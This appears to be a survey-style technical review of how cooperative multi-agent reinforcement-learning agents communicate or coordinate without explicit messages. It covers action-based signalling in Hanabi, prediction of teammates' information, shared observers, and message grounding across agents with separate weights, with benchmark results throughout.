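Suppose robot 1 waits when it has read nothing, but explores by choosing a random action 30% of the time. It goes left with probability 0.45 if the left door is open and 0.1 if the right door is open. If robot 2 has read nothing and sees robot 1 go left, it should put the chance that the left door is open at 0.45/0.55, about 82%. If robot 1 didn't explore, robot 2 could be certain that the left door is open.

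The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) keeps random exploration from obscuring what an action reveals during training by giving each agent both its teammate's last action and the teammate's greedy action. If robot 1 has read nothing but goes left by chance, robot 2 sees that the action taken was "left" and the greedy action was "wait", so it can infer that robot 1 has read nothing. This requires centralised training, since the greedy action isn't visible in the environment. After training, the agents stop exploring and the two actions are the same, so SAD needs no extra channel. It also needs no explicit public belief, because a recurrent network learns to interpret the actions.

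Hu and Foerster first tested SAD on a small card game from the BAD paper. Each of two players receives a card, 1 or 2. Player 1 chooses one of three actions, and player 2 sees that action before choosing its own. The players can always earn 8 without communicating, but they earn 10 on every deal only if player 1's action shows which card it holds. Ordinary independent Q-learning and BAD both averaged about 9.5. Adding the greedy action to Q-learning raised its average to 9.97.

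In Hanabi, SAD helped most in larger teams. Hu and Foerster compared it with a value decomposition network (VDN), which estimates the team's value as the sum of the agents' individual values. With five players, SAD averaged 22.06 points over 13 training runs, while VDN averaged 21.18. With two and three players, their scores differed by at most 0.05 points. Training the agents to also predict hidden features of the game raised the best two-player score from 24.01 to 24.08 but lowered the scores of larger teams.

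### Fixing a code in advance

If agents agree on a code before they start, they can look up what a teammate's action stands for instead of inferring why the teammate chose it. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Implicit Channel Protocol, which works this way. The protocol uses scouting actions, which mainly change what agents observe. These actions either have no effect on the state and reward or have the same effect whichever one the agent chooses. Hints in Hanabi fit this description because each uses up one token whatever it reveals. All other actions are called regular actions.

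At each step, an agent's action network picks either a regular action or "send". If it picks "send", a message network chooses a numbered message, and the fixed code turns the number into a scouting action. The teammates see the action and use the code in reverse to recover the number.

The agents still have to learn which message to send and how to react to it, and they can be trained in two ways. In the first, the code is random from the start, and gradients flow from the receivers back to the sender, as in DIAL. In the second, called the delayed map, the agents first learn to communicate over a direct channel. The designers then remove the channel, assign the learned messages to scouting actions and continue training. The messages may have to be compressed when they are assigned, because the direct channel may carry more of them than there are scouting actions.

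### The hat code

One action can deliver a different message to each teammate. The idea comes from puzzles in which players see everyone's hat except their own and must guess its colour. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard and colleagues describe HatBot, a program that applies the idea to five-player games. Each player holds four cards, so there are eight possible recommendations for a teammate. Recommendations 0 to 3 are to play one of the four cards, and 4 to 7 are to discard one. There are also eight kinds of hint, since the sender can name either a colour or a rank to any of four teammates.

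Suppose player A wants to make the recommendations in this table. A adds up their numbers, 3 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 14, and takes the remainder after dividing by 8, which is 6. A then gives a hint of kind 6. Each teammate sees the other three hands, works out the recommendations for them by the same rule and subtracts them:

| Player | Recommendation | Number | Sum of the other three | 6 minus that sum, modulo 8 |
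|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Play card 4 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| C | Discard card 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| D | Discard card 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| E | Play card 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 |

One choice among eight carries 3 bits, yet it gives each of the four teammates a separate 3-bit recommendation, because each can already work out the other three. A recommendation may therefore depend only on public information and the recipient's hand. If C's recommendation also depended on B's cards, B couldn't work it out. With only two players, there are no other recommendations to subtract, so the code has no advantage.

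### Tests of the Implicit Channel Protocol

In the game Guessing Numbers, three agents each have a digit that only the others can see, displayed as on a pocket calculator. On its turn, an agent either guesses its own digit or reveals whether one segment of a teammate's digit is lit. All the methods learned to guess correctly, but teams using the protocol with a random code needed 8.63 turns on average, compared with about 12.4 for teams trained with VDN. Three of those turns are guesses, so the teams using the protocol gave about 5.6 hints, while the VDN teams gave about 9.4.

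A hand-written hat code would need only two hints. Agent 1 can choose from 14 hints, enough to send the sum of the other two agents' digits modulo 10, and each teammate can work out their own digit from that sum. Agent 2 then sends agent 1's digit and all three guess, so the game takes five turns. The learned messages are more efficient than literal hints but still some way from the best possible.

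In Revealing Goals, four agents on a 5 × 5 grid each have a goal square that only their teammates can see. Each agent can move or reveal a neighbouring square to everyone. Teams using a random code scored 2.17 times as much as teams trained with VDN.

For four-player Hanabi, Wang and colleagues combined the delayed map with a hat code. Their best run averaged 24.91 points, with a perfect score in 91% of games. In their comparison, SAD averaged 23.81 points with 41.45% perfect games, and the best program that uses search averaged 24.96 points. Part of the gain over SAD comes from the hat code, which the designers built in. WTFWThat, a hand-written program with a hat code and no learning, already averaged 24.83 points, with a perfect score in 87.2% of games. The protocol's learned messages therefore added at most about 0.08 points to what a hat code had already achieved.

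### Actions with two purposes

An action that informs a teammate also has a direct effect, and the best action for one purpose may be bad for the other. BAD's agents sometimes tried to play a card that they knew wouldn't fit, as a signal to their partner, although this loses a life and a card. In bridge, every bid that describes a hand also raises the minimum for the next bid. Wittner cites this conflict as one reason implicit communication often performs worse than explicit messages.

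The Implicit Channel Protocol mostly avoids the conflict because it signals only with actions that have the same cost. But a code that ignores what a hint literally reveals may waste some of that information. Wang and colleagues shuffled one trained team's assignment of messages to hints in six different ways and continued training. Some of the new assignments led to higher scores with the same messages. The protocol also works only in environments with scouting actions. The robots in the two-door game have none, since every move affects the reward, and Wang and colleagues leave such environments to future work.

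Signals through actions can also be ambiguous. Wittner points out that agents have to distinguish a teammate's deliberate signals from its ordinary actions. If robot 1 goes left whenever it has read nothing, it isn't signalling, but its move looks the same as a deliberate signal. A fixed code removes this ambiguity if everyone uses it, but teammates who don't know it will misread the signals.

### The cost of inference

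Working out what an action implies takes more computation when more information is hidden. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that methods based on public information work only when little is hidden, as in Texas hold'em poker, where a player has one of 1,326 possible hands. Five-player Hanabi, by contrast, has more than 5 × 10²⁷ possible deals.

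Searching for better actions during play adds to the computation. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called SPARTA, in which agents start from a fixed policy. At each turn, an agent simulates many continuations of the game and may choose a better action than the policy's. Its teammates would misread that action if they assumed it came from the policy, so every agent repeats every teammate's search with the same random seed. A team of four therefore does each search four times.

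*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) estimates that extending this search to two moves, one for each player, would require comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies. The paper instead trains the policy a little further during the game, which raised the average two-player score from 24.23 to 24.62.

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, uses a trained network to generate plausible hidden cards, then plays out candidate actions on these samples. The network is trained on games that Ataraxos plays against copies of itself, so it learns what each action implies under Ataraxos's own policy. In Hanabi, Ataraxos set a new record for every number of players, and with two players it needed about a hundredth of the computation of the previous record holder.

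The table shows average scores by number of players when all players use the same method. SmartBot is a hand-written program with conventions like those people use.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat (hat code) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| SAD, best of 13 runs | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
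| Implicit Channel Protocol, best run | – | – | 24.91 | – |
| Learned policy with search | 24.62 | – | – | – |
| WTFWThat with search | – | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

Without search, WTFWThat's hat code outscored SAD with three, four and five players, by almost two points with five. With two players, it scored about 4.6 points lower than SAD.

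## Can agents work out what teammates see without being told?

An agent can work out from its own view what a teammate must be seeing, without waiting for the teammate to act. Suppose that in private rounds of the two-door game, each robot can see which way its partner is facing, and any robot facing the sign reads it. A robot that has read "left" and sees its partner facing the sign knows that its partner has read "left" too. The robots can then go to the open door when both have read the sign and wait otherwise. This earns ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5 = 6.25 in private rounds instead of 5, and raises the average over the whole game from 7.5 to 8.125.

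The robots can do this because they know the rule for who sees what, as with the field-of-view common knowledge described earlier. When nobody can write down such a rule, researchers train a network to predict what the teammate would have reported.

### From messages to predictions

TACO, short for "tacit cooperation", starts training with full communication and ends with none. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, built it on QMIX. At each step of training:

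1. Every agent i runs the same encoder on its own history, which gives a hidden state hᵢ.
2. Attention, the mechanism that TarMAC uses, gives each teammate j a weight wᵢⱼ. The weighted sum of the teammates' hidden states, vᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼhⱼ, is the real information that agent i receives.
3. A small network takes only hᵢ and produces v̂ᵢ, a prediction of vᵢ.
4. The agent mixes the two: v̄ᵢ = αv̂ᵢ + (1 − α)vᵢ.
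5. The agent uses hᵢ and v̄ᵢ to estimate the value of each of its actions, and QMIX's mixing network combines the agents' values as usual.

The weight α on the agents' predictions rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 over training, replacing the real information in the mixture. After training, the agents use only their predictions, so they no longer need a communication channel.

The training objective adds a reconstruction loss to QMIX's usual error, L_TD:

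L = L_TD + β × (1/n) Σ MSE(vᵢ, v̂ᵢ)

MSE is the mean squared error between the real and the predicted information, and Li and colleagues set β to 3 or 5. Both parts of the objective also adjust the attention weights, so the messages become easier to predict. This can be harmful if β is too large, because a message that never changed would be the easiest to predict but useless. In their tests, too high a β made it harder for the agents to learn to cooperate, and shorter messages gave better results.

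### Which information helps

Before building TACO, Li and colleagues tested what extra information helps QMIX agents on MMM2, a StarCraft map with ten allied units of three types. Giving each agent the whole state during battles didn't help. The average of the teammates' hidden states helped a little, and an attention-weighted sum of them helped a lot. They reason that two units standing close together should attack the same enemy, so each needs to know what the other is about to do, while a unit far away matters less.

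They also trained a simple network to predict each kind of information from one agent's history. It predicted the attention-weighted sum much more accurately than it did the average or the whole state. An agent's history already includes observations of its nearby teammates, which see much the same things as it does.

However, if an agent can easily predict a piece of information, it nearly has that information already. TACO computes v̂ᵢ from hᵢ, which the agent's network receives anyway, so v̂ᵢ adds no new information. An ordinary network could in principle learn to make the same inference. Tessera and colleagues found signs of this in plain MAPPO agents that had to cover different landmarks without a communication channel. The agents' actions depended on one another's private histories. TACO's advantage over QMIX must therefore come from easier learning, like the advantage of MACKRL's policy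 tree over separate policies.

### How well TACO works

Li and colleagues compared TACO with plain QMIX and with QMIX-Attention, whose agents exchange real messages throughout, using four training runs per method:

- On two hard SMAC maps, QMIX did about as well as QMIX-Attention, so messages had little to add. TACO was similar to QMIX-Attention on both and slightly better on one.
- On four "super hard" maps, QMIX did poorly. TACO matched or beat QMIX-Attention.
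- On three SMACv2 maps, TACO did better than QMIX-Attention. Li and colleagues had switched off the random unit types because they make it hard to form a stable way of communicating.
- In three scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulated football game, TACO beat the versions with and without messages.

Every player in the football scenarios sees the positions and movements of all players and the ball, so only teammates' intentions are left to predict. The results therefore aren't evidence that agents can reconstruct hidden observations.

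TACO can beat a team that exchanges real messages, even though its agents can't know more than that team does. Li and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss helps the attention mechanism pick out relevant information. The gradual change from real to reconstructed information also matters, since a version that trained with real information throughout learned more slowly on MMM2 and ended with worse results.

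The two-door game shows why a sudden change does harm. Suppose robots trained with messages encode "left" as −1, "nothing seen" as 0 and "right" as +1. In a private round, a robot that has read nothing can at best predict the average message, which is 0, so it acts as if its partner had also seen nothing and waits. The average reward falls to 4.375, as it does when a trained team loses its channel. A gradual change gives the robots time to learn to wait in private rounds, but they still can't earn more than the 7.5 available to robots without a channel.

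### Agreeing on a label

TACO's agents each predict a different vector of real numbers. Continuous predictions like these always differ slightly between agents, so COLA, the consensus-learning method of Xu and colleagues, uses shared labels instead.

COLA borrows its training method from image recognition, where a network learns to treat two altered copies of a photo as the same picture. Here the "copies" are the observations of different agents at the same moment. A teacher network and a student network each turn an observation into probabilities for K labels. Training minimises

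Σ H(P_T(zₐ), P_S(z_b)), summed over all pairs of different agents a and b

where P_T(zₐ) gives the teacher's probabilities for agent a's observation, P_S(z_b) gives the student's for agent b's, and H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the two match. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Giving every state the same label would also produce a perfect match, so COLA subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which pushes it to use all the labels. During execution, each agent uses the student's most probable label.

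Xu and colleagues used 4 labels for easy tasks and 32 for hard ones, so a label carries at most 5 bits. Adding the labels to QMIX raised its win rate on several SMAC maps and improved its results in football. On 3s5z, an easy map, 32 labels worked worst, but on MMM2, 16 or 32 worked much better than a few.

They also designed a task called Cooperative Pantomime, in which each of two agents has a target that only its partner knows, and the agents have no communication channel. COLA did better than MADDPG, an actor-critic method with a separate policy for each agent. But an agent can learn about its own target from its observations only if its partner's movements reveal it, so success here depends on signalling through actions.

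In *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), each agent models its teammates' perceptions, beliefs and actions from its own observations, and uses this model to choose which teammates to cooperate with.

### Choosing what to remember

A prediction can only be as good as the agent's memory. Liu, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Tacit Learning with Adaptive Information Selection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combined TACO's gradual change with a memory that learns what to keep. Their algorithm, SICA, has three parts:

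- The selection block takes the agent's recent observations and actions and filters them with a layer from Mamba, an architecture for language models. In one StarCraft example, a medical unit ignores data about shields because no unit nearby has one.
- The communication block combines the teammates' hidden states using attention.
- The regeneration block predicts the result from the agent's own history. The prediction gradually replaces the real information during training.

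In football, SICA scored higher than QMIX-Attention, which sends real messages, and CDS-QMIX, a strong method without messages:

| Method | Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | Hard counter-attack |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX-Attention | 0.605 | 0.397 |
| CDS-QMIX | 0.760 | 0.585 |
| SICA | 0.854 | 0.671 |

SICA also beat QMIX-Attention on the SMAC and SMACv2 maps. Part of the gain comes from the memory, because SICA did worse on two SMACv2 maps when Liu and colleagues replaced the selection block with an ordinary recurrent network. The gradual change also contributed, since SICA did better than both a version that never received real information and one that relied on it until just before the end of training.

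The method doesn't help everywhere. Liu and colleagues' figures show lower average rewards for MADDPG with SICA than without it on three small movement tasks, although they write that SICA improved the results. On Pantomime the average was −927 with SICA and −813 without, but the standard deviations of about 600 are too large to tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues also warn that predictions may fail when agents' observations are dissimilar, and Li and colleagues give the same warning about TACO.

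### When several states fit one history

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) show in *On Diffusion Models for Multi-Agent Partial Observability* that an agent can determine the state from its history τ alone only if S(τ), the set of all states that could have produced τ, contains a single state.

In their example, a target is in one of four areas, and four sensors each see two areas. If the target is in area 1, two sensors see it and know the state. Sensor 3 sees neither area 1 nor area 4, so it knows only that the target is in one of them. Only the true state is in all four sensors' sets of possible states, but the sensors must communicate to find it.

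If sensors sometimes miss a target, agents may not have enough information even when they pool what they see. In private rounds of the two-door game, if neither robot has read the sign, they have no way to tell which door is open. If only one has read it, that robot knows the answer, but the other robot's history fits "left" and "right" equally well.

A network that makes a single prediction minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the possible states. For sensor 3, that average is half a target in area 1 and half in area 4, which never happens. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It produces one plausible state, and different noise can lead to a different one.

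Yang and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks hide too little from agents to test this. When they cut the agents' sight range in SMACv2 from 9 to 3, MAPPO's win rate fell by only 0.03, so they removed the enemies' unit types and hit points from the agents' observations. On the modified SMAC, GlobeDiff inferred the state from each agent's own past observations and beat other methods on most maps. On the modified SMACv2, it used the current observations of all agents, so the agents had to communicate.

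Agents can use predictions to decide when a message is necessary. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent with only one possible state doesn't need to communicate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea in *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation*, where agents infer a consensus from their own views and send messages only when that consensus isn't enough. This greatly reduced communication.

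### Acting on different pictures of the world

Wrong predictions do the most harm when teammates make different mistakes. Suppose neither robot has read the sign in a private round, and each guesses what it says by picking "left" or "right" at random, then goes to that door. Half the time they choose different doors and lose 10. The other half they choose the same door, which is right as often as wrong, and average 0. They therefore average −5 overall, whereas waiting would earn 5. If they shared a random seed, they would always pick the same door and average 0, which is still worse than waiting. Even with a shared seed, agents with different histories could disagree, because different states would seem plausible to them.

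Wang and colleagues deal with such differences by passing one estimate of the state from agent to agent, with each agent adjusting it to fit its own history. On SMACv2 battles between five-unit Zerg teams, this roughly halved the squared error compared with one agent's estimate. If only some of the agents took part, the estimate could settle on a wrong state that happened to fit their histories.

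### Watching the same outsider

Agents that can't communicate can keep their beliefs about the world consistent by all watching the same thing. Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief*, use what they call a witness, an outsider whose behaviour depends on the team. In one task, predators have to drive a prey towards a goal. The prey moves away from all of them, so its path carries information about their positions.

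Mehlman and colleagues first trained a policy, which takes the full state as input, to imitate a hand-written central controller. They then recorded thousands of episodes and trained a belief network to estimate the teammates' states from the witness's recent behaviour, the known goal and the network's previous estimate. During execution, every agent watches only the witness and runs identical copies of both networks.

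In the comparison method, each agent can look at one teammate or the witness at each step. It picks the one it is least sure about and simulates the rest. The table shows the share of 1,000 episodes in which the team succeeded:

| Task | Witness | All watch the witness | Each chooses whom to watch | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a prey to a goal | Prey | 92.0% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
| Passing a football around an opponent | Opponent | 36.8% | 0.0% | 67.3% |
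| Shielding areas from a hostile drone | Hostile drone | 74.7% | 9.8% | 99.1% |
| Containing a fire | Fire | 71.0% | 49.3% | 98.6% |
| Meeting market demand with scarce material | Supplier | 97.5% | 38.3% | 97.5% |

The comparison agents' estimates drifted apart over time until the team could no longer recover. Agents that watched the witness made smaller errors and agreed more closely. However, the comparison method was at a disadvantage because it predicted teammates' moves with the hand-written controller, while the teammates followed a learned policy.

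The witness helps only if its behaviour contains the information the agents need. In the market task, the supplier bases each delivery on the producers' needs and total stockpile. These are the quantities the producers must know, so they performed as well as when they saw the full state. In the football task, the opponent simply chases the ball, and Mehlman and colleagues suggest that its path therefore gives little information about the players waiting for a pass.

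A witness also reveals more about the team as a whole than about individual teammates. The prey responds to the combined push of all the predators, and different arrangements of predators can produce the same push. Both methods estimated the differences between teammates poorly, but watching the witness gave better estimates of the team's centre.

Larger teams can therefore use a summary of the whole group. A swarm of 40 predators estimated its centre, orientation and shape, and 60 producers estimated their average stockpile and its spread. Both teams succeeded almost as often as with the full state.

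A witness that is also an opponent may have reasons to hide what it knows. Falco (2026), in *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*, analyses this as a game in which the witness observes a fact that no team member can determine alone. The witness chooses its best response to the team's policy, so the team can influence what the witness reveals. A sufficiently cautious policy can lead the witness to reveal the truth, even if the team can't safely use all of it. Mehlman and colleagues use witnesses that follow fixed rules, and leave tests against a deceptive opponent to future work.

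## Must agents share a model to understand one another?

Like the agents that watch a common witness, most of the teams described so far share something before they act:

| How the agents coordinate | What they share | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint actions from common knowledge | The policy tree, the rule for who sees what, and a random seed | Each agent carries out its part of a different joint action |
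| Messages | A way of writing messages and a way of reading them that fits it | The receiver misreads the message |
| Inference from actions | Knowledge of the partner's policy | The observer draws the wrong conclusion from a move |
| Predicted information | A predictor that has learned from the teammates' real messages | The agent acts on things its teammate never saw |

Agents can use different message codes, even though their policy trees have to be identical. In the two-door game, robot 1 could send X for "left" while robot 2 sends Y, and they would still earn 9.375 if each had learned the other's code.

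### What identical weights provide

Identical weights let a sender predict how the receiver will read its message. Suppose robot 1 has read "left" and sends the message X to robot 2, which has seen nothing. Robot 2 runs the same network, so it will go left if robot 1 would have done so in its position. Any update to how robot 1 reads X also applies to robot 2.

Sharing parameters also helps agents settle on what to communicate. In one game from Foerster and colleagues, two agents each saw a coloured digit and could send one bit. The bit could encode either the digit's colour or whether it was odd or even. Encoding odd or even earned a higher reward, but both agents had to encode the same feature. Parameter sharing was crucial for finding the best code.

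However, sharing a policy restricts what the team can do. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the result can get exponentially worse as the number of agents grows. For example, suppose n agents all see the same thing and choose A or B. They earn 1 if the first half choose A and the second half B, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If they all follow one policy and randomise independently, they do best by choosing A half the time, which earns 2 × (½)ⁿ on average. That is 0.125 for four agents and about 0.002 for ten.

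Giving the network each agent's identity number removes this obstacle in principle. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that shared networks can then converge to optimal policies. In practice, fully shared networks often still learn the same behaviour for every agent, according to Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) in *Prism*.

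### Agents with different bodies and sensors

In a mixed team, the same network output can mean different things for different agents. In StarCraft, it might make a Marine attack an enemy and a medical unit heal a teammate. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that sharing weights without distinguishing these meanings can also cause an exponential loss. Messages have the same problem. If robot 2's camera shows the sign's arrow mirrored, a shared encoder without identity numbers turns the same picture into the same message for both robots, although the picture stands for opposite doors.

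*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that agents normally need the same kinds of observations and actions to share weights, and that padding the shorter observation or action lists doesn't always work. But separate networks need more training data, because each learns from fewer experiences, and they may bring no benefit. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) found that the gain from separate policies disappeared as the agents' observations became richer, since agents with identical networks could then behave differently anyway.

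Other methods share only some of the weights. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define five ways in which agents can differ: what they observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect it, what they aim for and how they choose actions. For each one, they measure a distance between agents i and j,

d(i, j) = ∫ D[Fᵢ(· | x) ‖ Fⱼ(· | x)] p(x) dx

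where F is the function in question (for example, what an agent observes in state x), D measures the difference between two distributions, and p(x) is how often x occurs. In a test with two groups of two agents, the distances within a group were much smaller than those between groups. Their algorithm uses such distances to decide which agents share weights. In Prism, all agents share the main directions of each weight matrix, but each learns its own mask for how strongly to use them.

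All of these methods train the whole team together, with one set of rules for who shares what. Two companies whose robots meet in a warehouse are unlikely to exchange weights, so their robots would need a way to communicate that doesn't require shared weights.

### Messages that describe what the sender sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained agents that shared neither weights nor gradients. Each agent compresses φ, its internal summary of the image it sees, into a ten-bit message, and a second network, the decoder, produces a reconstruction φ̂ from that message. Training minimises ‖φ − φ̂‖². The reward trains how agents react to messages but not the network that writes them.

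If the sender's own decoder can recover the sender's observation from a message, another agent can learn to do so too. Messages therefore carry information before any receiver has learned to use them, so receivers can benefit from listening from the start. The agents don't need to use the same symbols for the same things.

Lin and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photo from one of ten categories and have to name the category of the other's photo. In the second, two agents have to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal. The table shows averages over ten training runs:

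| Method | Naming photos (reward, maximum 1) | Opening doors (reward, maximum 1) | Finding a goal (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Messages learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| The same, with bonuses for informative messages and for reacting to them | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Sending the policy network's full internal vector | 0.346 | 0.912 | 111.1 |
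| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Sending the autoencoder's ten bits worked about as well as sending the full vector, although the agents named only about a third of the photos correctly. When the messages were also trained on reward, results were worse on two of the three tasks and no better on the third.

An autoencoder doesn't distinguish what matters for the task from what doesn't. If the robots' cameras also showed a patterned wall, a short message might describe the pattern instead of the sign. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents report what they see indiscriminately. They also assume that all agents have the same architecture and autoencoding objective, which may not be true of real mixed teams.

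### Making separate codes alike

Agents with separate autoencoders can each learn a different code. *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposed a way to make the codes more alike. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the method, CACL. The idea resembles COLA's, but applies to messages instead of private labels. Messages that different agents send at about the same time are partial views of one state, so they should be similar.

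Each agent compares its own messages with the ones it has received. For a message m and another message h from the same episode, no more than a few steps apart, the loss is

−log [exp(m · h / η) / Σ exp(m · k / η)], summed over all other messages k in the batch

Training therefore makes m more like h and less like messages from other episodes. Lo and colleagues set η to 0.1, so a message with a similarity of 0.9 to m counts about 3,000 times as much in the sum as one with a similarity of 0.1. This loss trains only the part of the network that produces messages, and the reward trains the rest.

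In the pursuit task, four predators that can't see each other have to surround each of two prey on all four sides. In the search task, three agents look for a goal. The table shows how often the predators caught both prey, along with two measures of the agents' messages. Similarity compares the messages that different agents produce from the same observations, and a value of 1 means the messages point in exactly the same direction. The last column shows how often a classifier could tell from the messages which of five regions contained the goal.

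| Method (separate weights) | Caught both prey | Similarity, pursuit | Goal region identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48% | – | – |
| DIAL | 33% | 0.66 | 68% |
| Bonus for reacting to messages | 50% | 0.66 | 78% |
| Autoencoder | 52% | 0.89 | 76% |
| CACL | 67% | 0.95 | 91% |

CACL's agents learned nearly the same communication code without sharing weights. Their similarity scores are inflated because messages consist of numbers between 0 and 1, so even unrelated messages point in roughly similar directions. Each method's capture rate comes from 60 episodes, so CACL's lead over the autoencoder is only nine episodes, and the autoencoder's lead over no communication is two.

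The codes became similar because the agents trained side by side. Agents from different training runs cooperated poorly, as the next section explains.

Contrastive learning can also help when sensors change. *TACTIC* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) first trains the networks that write and read messages, using recorded episodes in which the agents' sight range varies at random. This training aligns what an agent can work out from its view and messages with the full state. *TACTIC* then freezes these networks and trains the policy. On SMACv2, the resulting teams coped better than teams trained with other methods at sight ranges they hadn't trained on, especially very short and very long ones. The agents still share one policy, but the message networks don't depend on it or on the reward.

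### The noise that messages add

Messages can also make training less stable. In *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) study teams in which each agent has its own critic. The critics exchange messages during training, but the policies never receive any, so the agents don't need to understand one another afterwards.

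With perfect messages, a critic's estimate matches on average that of a central critic that sees everything. But each estimate depends on which message the sender drew. Suppose the central critic would value an action at 5, and the message moves the estimate to 3 or 7 with equal probability. The average is still 5, but the average square rises from 25 to 29. This extra spread carries over to the policy's gradient. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance is never lower than with a central critic, whether or not the messages contain noise.

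Their remedy subtracts a baseline that depends on the message:

b(hᵢ, m) = E[Q(hᵢ, aᵢ, m) S] / E[S]

Here S is the squared length of the gradient of log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and the averages are over the agent's actions. If a message raises the value of every action by 2, the baseline also rises by 2, so the difference between value and baseline stays the same. A second term keeps each policy close to the policy implied by its critic's values, because the critic is trained on actions that agents chose without messages.

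Zhu and colleagues added both terms to a version of IPPO whose critics communicate. Across eight training runs, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell on all six maps, for example from 2.14 to 0.46 on a StarCraft map with five Marines against six. The modified version also won more often than every other method on three of the four StarCraft maps. On the fourth, where a flying scout must guide ten exploding units, a centrally trained method did best. On another map with different unit types, MAPPO led for about the first 15 million of 20 million steps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that central training tends to help more when agents have different roles.

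The measurements only partly support the theorem. Without the remedy, the gradients of IPPO with messages varied more than MAPPO's on three maps and less on the other three. The theorem covers only the effect of messages, whereas these runs compare whole algorithms.

### Codes from outside the team

A designer can also fix the code in advance. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents learn a small language while they learn a task. A hand-written program, the oracle, describes each observation in this language. In a pursuit game the language has six words (prey, north, south, east, west and center), and an agent that sees a prey in the top right of the map learns to send "Prey North East". Each agent has its own weights and learns both to produce the oracle's descriptions and to match descriptions with observations.

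On five tasks, these agents did better than three kinds of agents that developed their own codes, including one that used an autoencoder. Their messages averaged 1.19 words. Toquebiau and colleagues then varied the training and the messages separately in the pursuit game:

- Agents that wrote their own messages did about as well as agents that sent the oracle's perfect descriptions.
- Agents that learned the language but sent nothing did better than silent agents that hadn't learned it.
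- Among agents that sent the oracle's descriptions, those that had learned the language did better.
- Agents that sent their raw observations did worse than all agents that sent words.

Learning to describe what they see therefore improved the agents' own understanding of the task, and not all of their lead over other methods comes from better messages.

Toquebiau and colleagues also formed teams of four from agents trained in up to four different runs. Agents with self-made codes became clearly less successful as the teams became more mixed. Agents with a taught language lost less and stayed ahead. Success also fell for a comparison method that trains agents to send vectors close to a language model's representation of the descriptions, by about as much as for the self-made codes. However, all the runs used the same oracle, architecture and training method, so the test is more like combining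 agents from one developer than from four.

The oracle requires someone to decide which facts matter. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) leave this decision to a language model, which writes the message code as a program. The model receives a description of the task and of each number in the state and the observations. It then revises its program twice. Before each revision, a network tries to reconstruct the state from each agent's history and messages. The first revision adds information that agents couldn't recover, and the second reduces differences between agents in what they can recover.

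On the map with the scout and ten exploding units, the first program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout. This helped little, because the other units didn't know where the scout was. The first revision added the scout's position, and the second added a fixed reference point and the identity numbers of the units in view. Averaged over several maps, the win rate rose from 68.5% with the first program to 77.8% after the first revision and 82.9% after the second. Programs written by five language models had win rates between 79.8% and 82.9%.

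The agents run the language model's program during battles without using the model itself. On SMACv2 the method won 67.9% of Terran battles, compared with 61.7% for QMIX without messages and 64.8% for QMIX with the full state. Since the method beat even agents that see everything, some of the gain must come from how its agents process information. Another developer could run the same program and send the same messages, but all agents still share one set of weights in the network that reads them.

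### How much must agents share?

Agents can understand messages without having identical weights, as the autoencoder, CACL and language experiments show. But both sides need to know the same code, which in these experiments came from training together or from a designer. None of the experiments combined agents with different architectures from different developers.

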